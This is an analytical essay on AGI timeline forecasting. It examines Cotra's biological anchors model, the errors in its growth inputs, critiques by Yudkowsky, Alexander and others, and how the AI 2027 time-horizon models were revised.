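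A commenter on the *Reply* distinguished the question of when AGI will arrive from the question of what to do about it, and Karnofsky accepted the distinction. The commenter could sympathise with placing the burden of proof on people who say AGI will come soon, but thought that the burden on what to do probably ought to fall on people who want to do nothing. People who think AGI is more than a generation away can easily put off preparing and be unready if it comes sooner, while those who prepare early will often be better placed even if it comes later than they expected.

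Karnofsky replied that he often acts as though AGI were about 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thinks his efforts would matter most if that were true, although his median at the time was nearly forty years away. The two positions are consistent, just as a person can take an umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is only 30%. The commenter's point concerns the consequences of being wrong, which do not change the probability that AGI arrives by a certain year. A forecaster who moved her dates earlier to be on the safe side would mislead anyone who then allowed for those consequences separately.

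### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people draw a more comforting conclusion from uncertainty than Humbali does. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes people arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and that when somebody has no idea when something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon".

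He was criticising Cowen, who had called the future of AI radically uncertain. A more charitable version of Cowen's argument would be that uncertainty counts against any one specific outcome, and catastrophe is only one of many. Applied to dates, this would make AGI unlikely to arrive in any particular year, whether 2030 or 2070, but it gives no reason to prefer the later year.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander applies the same criticism to people who dismissed Cotra's report. They took her model's imperfections as permission to keep believing that nothing unusual would happen. He credits Yudkowsky with pointing out that there is uncertainty on both sides, and that an unreliable forecast can mean the situation is more dangerous than it seemed. He advises using such forecasts as small pieces of evidence that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

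Arguing that AGI must be close because nobody knows when it will arrive would be equally fallacious. Alexander's claim that AGI might arrive soon is enough to justify taking the possibility seriously, but anyone who thinks it probably will arrive soon needs evidence for that.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Cotra allowed for great uncertainty about the computation required, but Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that Cotra's model was still overconfident. It used single fixed values for how quickly computation gets cheaper and how quickly algorithms improve, when each should have been a distribution that could change over time.

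The date of 2045 in the earlier medium-horizon example assumed that better methods halve the required computation every two and a half years. If they halve it every 15 months, the date is about 2039, and if they halve it every five years, the date is about 2052. A forecaster who thought these three rates equally likely would keep 2045 as her middle date and add six or seven years of uncertainty on either side.

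The effect on the early years is larger than this suggests. At the faster rate, the largest training run affordable in 2031 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, instead of 2 × 10^29. That is close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, so nearly half of that anchor's 20% weight would count towards arrival by 2031. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had used distributions for these rates, a formal analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on them and given more weight to very early AGI. Her model put less than 10% on dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

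Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also had doubts that he could not account for by changing the growth rates. To allow for these, he compared his adjusted version of the model with a separate personal forecast.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model, as Hobbhahn gives it | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Hobbhahn's version of the model | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
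| Hobbhahn's personal forecast | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

His personal forecast is five years later at the median, though he says he found arguments for both very short and much longer timelines convincing. His doubts moved the date later because the factors he lists as missing from the model, including wars, pandemics and economic crises, would mostly delay AI. In a December 2023 update to the same post, he thought even his most aggressive version of the model was too slow, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

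A forecaster who wants to allow for the failure of a whole model has to choose something to use in its place, such as Davidson's estimate. Giving three quarters of the weight to Cotra's results and a quarter to Davidson's, and ignoring the difference between TAI and AGI, produces probabilities of 13% by 2036 and 65% by 2100. These are close to Karnofsky's figures, although he did not say he calculated them this way. Giving that quarter to a forecast like Yudkowsky's instead would move the result towards earlier dates.

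## Explicit models against trained intuition

Davidson and Hobbhahn responded to doubts about Cotra's estimates by offering different estimates. Yudkowsky would discard her calculation and rely on his own judgement, which he has trained by watching forecasts fail since he was a teenager. He has an opinion about when AGI will arrive, but he won't express it in numbers.

### A judgement without a number

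In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives further reasons for refusing to name a year. He fears that if he put his intuitions into words as probabilities and relied on them, they would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also finds AGI dates bad for his mental health and worries that other people would cope less well. He says he has never tried to force a median out of himself, but he doesn't offer this as a defence, because anyone who plans as though some futures were more likely than others either has an implicit distribution or is acting incoherently. He concedes that his conduct implies a median well before 2050.

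Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of judgement in the dialogue with two ways in which Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation might be too low. Slow chemical changes that strengthen the connections between neurons might need more computation than Moravec allowed, or intelligence might require simulating every molecule that passes between neurons. Humbali finds the two ideas equally plausible. Yudkowsky thinks the first is the sort of surprise scientists often run into and the second is absurd, and he says he can tell them apart because he has often been surprised himself. He says he can refute any particular bad idea but doesn't know how to teach other people his sense of which ideas to reject.

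A trained sense of this kind deserves trust when the person has had many chances to be wrong and find out. Yudkowsky has had such chances with claims about neuroscience and algorithms, but nobody has had them with the arrival of AGI. He accepts this, writing that a wise forecaster will admit that her probabilities about timing are intuitive and won't expect them to be very good. People foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes without getting the years right. He claims that calculating from biology makes a forecaster worse at predicting when AGI will arrive, though he doesn't claim to be good at it himself.

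A commenter on the dispute gave this position a more precise form. The commenter's Yudkowsky has an intuitive model of an inhomogeneous Poisson process, meaning events that arrive at random at a rate that changes over time. If λ(t) is the rate at which working AGI systems arrive t years from now, then

P(no AGI within T years) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt)

and the median is the T that makes this one half. Suppose the rate is now 2% a year. If it stays there, the median is 35 years away. If it grows by 10% a year, the median is 15 years away, and if it grows by 20% a year, 11 years. Two people could agree that AGI is very unlikely to arrive this year and still be decades apart on the median, because they disagree about how quickly the field is speeding up. A person can have a feeling about that without being able to say whether it amounts to 10% or 20%.

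The commenter's own model drew a little on biological anchors and more on benchmark trends, how impressive systems seemed, and a vague sense of how often breakthroughs and slumps occur. The commenter thought that somebody with no intuitive model would do well to start from Open Philanthropy's distribution, and wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky would call that a mistake. The dialogue suggests that he would. He tells Humbali, who wants to start from the evolutionary estimate, that every second of attention he gives it is making him stupider, and he advises throwing out Cotra's whole model so that it can't influence anyone's thinking. This is the least plausible part of his position. A forecaster who knows that an estimate is weak can give it little weight, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people can't do this.

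### Why Cotra preferred a model

Cotra had considered forecasting from a general sense of progress, which she called "subjective impressiveness extrapolation". On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked her why she had reasoned from biology when many AI researchers compare what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today, and extend the line. She answered that nobody agrees on what the vertical axis of that graph measures.

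She had heard some people say that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away. Others said that it had mastered vision, hearing, movement and language, so putting the pieces together would take only a couple of years. Progress might be measured by the share of jobs automated, by comparison with a bee, a fish, a bird and a primate, or by comparison with a baby, a toddler and a schoolchild, and each measure gives a very different date. In her experience, people who forecast this way choose one measure and are too confident in it, and anyone who collected all of them systematically would end up more uncertain than her model is.

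Filan suggested that biology might then be supplying false precision, if looking directly at AI leaves the date wide open and brains give a narrower answer. Cotra replied that she really was uncertain between about 10 and 80 years, not between one year and a thousand. She thought that her anchors, and reports like Davidson's, replaced an endless argument about the axis with something people could at least partly measure. Her reply works only if what they measure is connected to the date. Yudkowsky compares the method to looking for keys under the streetlight because he thinks there is little or no connection, so they disagree here about the evidence, not about the value of measurement.

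The explicit model has practical advantages even for people who reject its conclusion. Cotra published it as a spreadsheet, and during the interview she raised the initial amount someone would spend on a training run from $1 billion to $100 billion, which increased the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Critics could also see where they disagreed with her. She said almost all of them objected to the weights she had given the anchors, some because they thought the lifetime anchor would work and others because they thought training would take at least as much computation as evolution.

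Cotra could also say what would change her forecast. She imagined a puzzle game that gives no score until the player solves the level, which takes a good human player about an hour. If researchers trained a model to play it with much less computation than an effective horizon of that length implies, she would put a lot more weight on her short-horizon anchor, and her dates would move earlier. Yudkowsky doesn't state a median, so nobody can work out how far a given experiment should move it, and anyone who wants to know whether he has changed his mind has to ask him.

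### What the spreadsheet conceals

A published model can still contain judgements that few readers notice. Cotra called the weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she gave every anchor the same weight as a check, the median hardly moved, but the chance of arrival within five or ten years changed a good deal, and those years mattered most to Open Philanthropy. She also told Filan that she had basically made up the limits on how far algorithms could improve under each anchor, with almost no evidence. She had reason not to worry much about these limits, since they take effect only after about 2060, but readers can't tell from a figure in a spreadsheet how much research went into it.

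Yudkowsky thinks admitting uncertainty can make this worse. When his OpenPhil character asks for credit for trying several calculations and listing the ways they could be wrong, he answers that readers will probably give more authority to a long, careful report full of alternative calculations. The warning is fair, but it applies to anyone who writes at length, including Yudkowsky.

A commenter under *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggested that social pressure had more or less settled the headline date. On this view, if Cotra had started with a different estimate of algorithmic progress, the input that failed, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter suspected ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit, and pointed out that Cotra's later revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that looking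 into it had made him believe this less, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, which left her little freedom. On AXRP Cotra named two sources, OpenAI's measurement of image recognition and an older report by Katja Grace on six fields, so she had somewhat more choice than he allowed. But Alexander and the commenter could at least argue about particular numbers. An intuition formed among people who expect AGI soon is open to the same suspicion, and it gives an outsider nothing to inspect.

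*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the tournament forecasters' estimates into Cotra's model and found that the forecasters' overall dates for transformative AI were later than the dates their own inputs implied. The forecasters may have known of obstacles that the model leaves out, or found its conclusion too strange to accept. The comparison can't show which, but nobody would have noticed the gap without an explicit model.

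### Whether a good model should predict the near future

Yudkowsky proposes a test for anyone who claims to know when AGI will arrive. He allows that somebody may know more than he does, but he would expect that person to make bold predictions about the next few years too, or at least to describe what the world will look like before the end. Predicting when something will be invented is so hard that a model able to do it ought to be able to make easier predictions first.

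Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character objects that a wide distribution doesn't claim to predict the date precisely, so a forecaster who gives one need not describe the near future in detail. The character adds that Yudkowsky must have a median too, and asks why he doesn't face the same demand. Yudkowsky answers that a model solid enough to produce a median of 2050, even with a wide distribution around it, should also imply something about the years before. He exempts himself because he doesn't claim that his probabilities come from a solid model.

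The test has some merit, because forecasts of arrival dates are nearly impossible to score early. Suppose one forecaster's median is 10 years away and another's is 30, and both assume a constant chance of arrival each year. The first gives a 71% chance that AGI won't arrive within five years, and the second gives 89%. Five years without AGI would therefore favour the second forecaster by only about five to four. To find out sooner which of them to trust, we need something else they disagree about. Yudkowsky himself recommends that two people who have concentrated their probability in different places find an experiment on which their models differ.

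But the objection is right that a wide distribution needn't come with a vivid story. Cotra's model also passes a modest version of the test. It forecasts the price of computation and the largest training budget by year, such as $1 billion for a single run in 2025, and anybody could check these forecasts within a few years. But it doesn't predict abilities, such as whether a system trained with a thousandth of the required computation would write good essays or fail to finish a paragraph. For that reason, a commenter under Alexander's 2026 article wanted forecasters to spend less effort on dates. The commenter argued that somebody living before the industrial revolution would have done more good by working out which industries it would change first than by guessing the year.

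### The records

Yudkowsky's early record is poor by the standard he sets for others. He gave 2020 as the date for self-improving AI, and in 1999 he wrote that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Neither happened. He acknowledges the 1999 forecast in the dialogue because Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought he should. He does so reluctantly, since he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could have done better. He also defends having made the forecast at 19, when almost nobody in his circle attached probabilities to forecasts. He argues that giving a plain wrong date at least let him notice he was wrong, whereas a wide distribution around the same date would have kept him from noticing.

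*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collected further examples, including predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that Yudkowsky's own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel judged the record "at best fairly mixed" and thought Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He worried mainly that newcomers might defer to a famous figure without knowing how much other researchers disagreed. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong.

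One reader replied that people who open up a new subject can't be judged like weather forecasters, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry". Another answered that whether someone is an unusually original thinker and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight are separate questions. Yudkowsky's errors about timing bear directly on how much weight his probabilities deserve, and nearly all of them were predictions of dates that were too early.

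Yudkowsky's record on the development of AI itself is better, though he has mostly described it in retrospect. He claims that events fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated in 2008 whether AI would improve suddenly. He had argued that AI designs would generalise without much tinkering for each field. He was surprised by how far this held for AlphaGo and GPT-3, and concluded that he had forgotten to treat his claims as lower limits. He credits others with bolder successful predictions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind foresaw that deep learning would work and would master Go, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, foresaw that simply enlarging networks would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would soon stall has held up less well.

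In their arguments of 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano both estimated the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its tournament panels a similar question in 2022. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score.

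| Forecaster | Chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% |
| AI and other domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% |
| Christiano | about 8% |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% |

Yudkowsky did best on a question where he and Christiano had deliberately looked for a disagreement, but he still thought the event unlikely, and a single question can't establish that his judgement is better in general. The superforecasters' result is more informative because it fits a pattern. They had earned their title by forecasting politics and economics accurately, but across four AI benchmarks in the same tournament they gave an average probability of about 10% to what actually happened, compared with about 25% for the experts. Their general forecasting skill, which is itself a trained intuition, did not carry over to a field that was changing this fast.

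### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, gave forecasters the kind of axis Cotra had found missing. It is measured in hours of skilled human work and has risen fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. In a comment under his 2026 article, Alexander explained the simplest way to use it. Models could then match people on tasks of about six hours, and that length was doubling every five months. Twelve doublings in five years would take it to about 24,600 hours, or twelve years of full-time work, enough for most things people do. He thought trend lines like this had a good record. Another commenter objected that he was assuming that no slump in funding or research would interrupt the trend.

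Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, built a more elaborate model for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario it published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, tried to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best engineers but much faster. In one version of the model, they estimated the present horizon, its doubling time and the horizon such a system would need, then allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

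In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticized an assumption to which the forecast gave a large share of the weight, that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the starting length hardly affects how long AI takes to reach tasks of one working month.

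| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 86 months | 39 months |

Starting from a present-day horizon 900 times shorter delays the result by nearly four years if the doubling time is fixed, but by eleven months if it shrinks. Titotal made this point by entering an absurdly short present-day horizon and still getting superhuman coders within a few years. Titotal also complained that the model did not reproduce METR's past measurements when run backwards, and that a curve the forecasters' colleagues had shown to the public did not come from the model.

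Lifland accepted several of the corrections and thanked titotal for them, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything people do can handle a task of any length, so its horizon is unlimited. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes unlimited, so growth must speed up at some point. This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually speed up, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun or that it follows the particular formula on which the early dates depended.

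In December 2025 the project replaced the model with one that relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar. The new model simulates how research speeds up as AI takes over programming and then the choice of experiments, while new ideas become harder to find. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the April model had, mainly because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. Early in 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

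Kokotajlo's own median for the automation of coding was about 2030 at the end of 2025. In April 2026 he moved it up to about 2028, partly because the time horizon was by then doubling every four to four and a half months. Lifland's date stayed roughly two years later than his. They use the same model and disagree because each adjusts its output for what he thinks it leaves out. Titotal could find the flaw in the accelerating curve because the forecasters had published their code, but nobody can check these personal adjustments by running code.

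## Which of the report's inputs turned out wrong

Cotra published her growth inputs in 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that she predicted spending and the price of computation well but algorithmic progress badly, which made her forecast date about twenty years too late.

He took the measured rates from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a newer model that Tom Davidson published for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of the training software, the FLOP a dollar buys and the dollars spent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he estimated AGI's compute requirement by Cotra's method and added the effect of AI systems that take over part of AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both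 models use the growth inputs in the same way, so most of Crox's criticisms of Davidson also apply to Cotra.

### Spending, prices and the length of runs

In Cotra's forecast, the largest budget grows much faster up to 2025 than afterwards. The table shows her assumptions as yearly growth factors, so 1.3 means growth of 30% a year. The last column shows Epoch AI's measured trends.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
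|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 2.7 |
| Computation in the largest run | 5.3 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 6.8 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 10.7 |

Cotra's forecast for 2025 itself was good. She had expected a run costing $1 billion and using 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, and it probably used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI could have afforded a $1 billion run, since it spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, and Cotra's model forecasts what developers can afford.

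Superforecasters who made the same forecast two years later did worse. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and actual spending had passed that by 2023. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* predicted that both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' would be wrong, the superforecasters' by much more. It estimated $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main figure and her conservative one of $300 million.

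The evidence on prices is less clear. GPT-4.5's cost and computation imply about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra had assumed for 2025. But the XPT analysts used a separate Epoch AI estimate, which by 2023 had already passed both the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 for 2024 and a much higher figure that Cotra gave in 2022. The estimates may differ partly because training runs use only a third to a half of a chip's full speed. Prices have fallen at close to the rate Cotra assumed, according to Epoch AI's figures.

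Alexander says Cotra and Davidson both ignored one input, the length of training runs. He defines spending as money for chips and data centres, so a company that runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the computation at no extra cost. Cotra and Davidson define it as the cost of the computation in one run, which doubles when the run lasts twice as long, so their spending input already includes run length. This difference in definitions probably explains why Alexander finds them close on spending. By their definition, the measured yearly growth of 3.6 times in computation and 1.35 times in FLOP per dollar implies that spending grew about 2.7 times a year, twice as fast as Cotra's rate after 2025.

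That comparison is between a past trend and a forecast for the rest of the century. Budgets that grow by a factor of 2.7 each year from $400 million would reach 1% of American GDP, Cotra's ceiling, in about 2032. Her slower rate may still prove to be a fair average for the decades after 2025.

Alexander also gives the wrong total for the two forecasters. He writes that they expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it actually improved by a factor of 10.7. The 10.7 is the measured growth in computation, 3.6, multiplied by the measured algorithmic progress, 3.0, with some rounding. The 3.6 he attributes to Cotra and Davidson seems to be the measured figure for computation, copied from the wrong column. Cotra's rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.3 and 2.4, and Davidson's original settings gave about 2.5, so the gap between forecast and measurement was wider than Alexander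 says.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would have cut the cost only 11-fold over the same period.

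The measured efficiency gain is sensitive to small choices in training. Hernandez and Brown found that changing how smoothly the step size shrinks during training often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If the original AlexNet had made 62 passes through its data instead of 90, its accuracy would have been almost the same, but the measured gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold.

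Her other source was Grace's report on six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulations. Cotra did not examine it in detail, but Christiano told her it was consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, partly because both sources measured narrow problems with clear benchmarks. Large groups of researchers could improve on those directly, but nobody had built a transformative model to improve on. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total requirement fell by half. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

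Alexander's figure of 30% a year corresponds to a halving every 32 months, twice Hernandez and Brown's 16. The measured rate of 3.0 times a year corresponds to a halving every seven and a half months, about half their figure. So Cotra's source and her adjustment to it contributed about equally to the error. Alexander puts more of the blame on the source, saying in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that her date would still have been much too late if she had adjusted the number in the other direction.

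The study itself contained reasons to expect faster progress. In machine translation, the computation needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. The rates were faster for Go and the video game Dota 2, though each came from a single research group over a year or less. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method missed the biggest gains, those that first made a level of performance possible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken a thousand times more computation, and concluded that 44-fold might be a strong underestimate.

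Cotra's argument was reasonable for someone who pictured a transformative model as a collection of separate skills. But companies went on to train general language models, and researchers could measure improvement directly by how well the models predicted text. That made the target much more like the narrow benchmarks than she had expected.

Alexander offers another explanation, that matching AlexNet was an easy task and progress is faster on hard ones. He says the measured speed can vary by an order of magnitude with the task's difficulty. Hernandez and Brown had checked for this by repeating the analysis at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, and got a halving every 17 months. Two accuracy levels on one image benchmark are too few to rule out an effect of difficulty, but the check gave Cotra no sign that difficulty was important. Later measurements on the same benchmark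 also show faster progress, so the easy task can't be the whole explanation.

### How uncertain the rate still is

Epoch AI studied a hundred image-recognition models and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes Hernandez and Brown's rate, and its slow end just reaches the fastest rate Cotra assumed.

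Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small language models give a slower rate than Epoch AI's figure of 3.0. Their total gain between 2012 and 2023 works out to about 2.1 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6.

| Estimate | Time to halve the requirement | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as Alexander gives her rate | 32 months | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters, image recognition, 2024 to 2030 | 19 months | 1.5 |
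| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language, 2012 to 2023 | 11 months | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, the rate Alexander uses | 7.5 months | 3.0 |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation over three years | 6 months | 3.9 |

Every measured rate is faster than Cotra's, so she clearly underestimated algorithmic progress, though by how much is far less certain. If the true rate is 2.1, her error was much smaller than Alexander's comparison of 30% with 200% suggests. Algorithmic progress was the only growth input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, and their forecast was closer to the later measurements.

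### What the errors did to the date

Alexander puts the distance from 2020's AI to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, covering that distance takes about 22 years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes about 12. On his figures, correcting the inputs moves AGI from 2042 to 2032. At 2.4 times a year, Cotra's actual rate after 2025, it takes about 32 years, ending in 2052, which happens to be her median.

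This arithmetic treats the requirement as a single known number and the growth rate as constant. Cotra used a distribution of requirements, assumed spending would grow rapidly before 2025, and capped it later. The earlier medium-horizon example includes these changes in spending and lets readers correct one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
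| Spending at 1% of GDP from 2025 onwards | 2044 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found | 2039 |
| Methods improve 3.0 times a year | 2032 |
| Methods improve 3.0 times and computation grows 3.6 times a year | 2030 |

Faster spending alone brings the date forward by only about a year, even if a company reaches the budget ceiling in 2025. In the original example, the budget is already near that ceiling by 2045. Faster algorithmic progress has no ceiling in the table and brings the date forward by about thirteen years. This supports Alexander's claim that correcting that one parameter would have got Cotra very close to current forecasts. The third row supports his comment that her source alone would still have given too late a date.

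The last two rows ignore Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement. With an improvement of 3.0 times a year, algorithms would reach those limits in about 2030, some thirty years earlier than at her rates. Correcting the rate but keeping the limits therefore gives a later date than the one in the table.

Alexander also reports that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. The growth rates alone moved the model's central date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, in terms of 2022 methods. Crox conceded that the 2.5% estimate was hard to ground in data. The corrected model therefore agrees with the forecasts of 2026 partly because of a judgement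 about how capable AI already was, and the same judgement influences those forecasts.

### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, including enough to rerun evolution. Alexander never fully understood the objection. He saw continued progress in hardware as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth first.

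The meteor comparison is too generous to Cotra, because her results depend heavily on falling prices. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025 and nothing else changed, the medium-horizon training run would become affordable in about 2062 instead of 2045. The date depends just as heavily on better methods, and freezing those at their 2020 level would delay it to about 2066.

Hardware prices have also mattered little so far. From AlphaStar to GPT-4.5, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 2,000-fold. Budgets grew 400-fold, while computation per dollar grew only about fivefold. Companies reached the levels that Cotra forecast for 2025 mostly by spending more, and they can't keep increasing their spending this fast for many more years. If AGI needs much more computation than they can buy by the early 2030s, progress will depend on prices and methods, and nostalgebraist's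 objection will become more relevant.

Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, so readers should trust her numbers even less. This was the better criticism because it identified the input that failed and relied only on what Cotra had written. Alexander calls nostalgebraist "spiritually correct", because a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters that its author has barely researched.

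### Yudkowsky's either-or

Yudkowsky's criticism went further, since he thought no choice of inputs would make the method work. Alexander thinks the evidence since 2020 counts against this view, because progress has come largely from computation, researchers have been able to express improvements in method as a multiple of it, and no new paradigm has made the measure useless. He finds only two breaks in the trends. The first came in about 2010, when the size of training runs began to grow faster, and Cotra already knew about it. The second came around 2024, when the length of the tasks that models could complete began to rise faster and developers started to have models use much more computation while answering.

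He thinks the second break is too small to explain Cotra's error. The tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for reasoning models equals only about one year of growth at the measured rate.

Yudkowsky deserves more credit than Alexander gives him for his GPT-2 backtest, which was evidence that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was too slow. He published it two months before Alexander's first review of the dispute. He concluded that no rate would work, but a halving time one-half to one-quarter as long as Cotra's would have brought her forecast close to current ones.

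Alexander credits Yudkowsky with an either-or argument for earlier dates. If deep learning could lead to AGI quickly, AGI would come before 2050. If it would take until the 2050s, people would probably find a better paradigm first, so AGI would still come before 2050. Alexander judges that the first possibility came true, and that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI earlier than Cotra did.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from Cotra, who also allowed for routes that need less compute. Yudkowsky also doubted the half of the argument that Alexander says came true, since he expected the GPT design to stall. That half coming true therefore shows little about whether he had good reasons for believing the other half.

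It is also too early to say that either possibility has come true. Alexander judges Cotra's date too late by comparing it with other forecasts, and he says forecasters in 2026 mostly expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If AGI arrives in 2048, her median will have been off by four years, despite the error in her inputs.

### The requirement itself

All of these corrections concern how quickly effective compute grows. Nobody has yet measured how much of it AGI needs, which the biological anchors were supposed to estimate. Alexander writes that the anchors "match nicely" with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it feels from AGI, but he is judging the remaining distance by feel.

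He does claim that the anchor based on seconds has already failed, because models can complete tasks that take people hours. He concludes that the AGI requirement probably involves weeks or months. This argument confuses METR's time horizon, which describes a finished model, with Cotra's effective horizon, which describes its training. If a model learned mainly from short examples and then completed a task of several hours, that would be evidence for a short effective horizon, since it would show that long training examples were unnecessary.

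The anchors' estimates can be tested only by training models with that much computation. If training methods became 3.0 times as efficient each year from 2020, GPT-4.5's training was equivalent to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, and GPT-4.5 did not transform the world. This counts against the lower half of that anchor's range, though Cotra had given the whole anchor only 5% of the weight.

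At the measured rate of growth, the largest training runs would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030 or 2031. Reaching the long-horizon median of 10^38 by the mid-2030s would require budgets beyond Cotra's ceiling. If the runs of the next few years produce transformative AI, the lower anchors will look like good guesses. If they don't, the later dates in Cotra's distribution will become more plausible again, even after correcting every growth input.

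## How Cotra and Karnofsky shortened their forecasts, and why

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier. This was long before anyone had established that her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was too low, and most of her reasons were unrelated to that estimate. She has changed her dates again since then, though not always for the same event.

| When | What she forecast | Central date |
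|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TAI | about 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI, with automated AI research counting as enough | about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs | about 2036 |
| 2026 | AI better than the best people at any remote computer task | early 2030s |

### The 2022 forecast

In 2020, Cotra forecast a 15% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036, which she raised to 35% in 2022. This roughly tripled the odds, from 15:85 to 35:65, so she was treating everything she had learned in those two years as about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability for 2050 rose less, from about 50% to 60%.

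| Period | Chance that TAI arrives in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2026 | 10% | about 2.5% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.3% |
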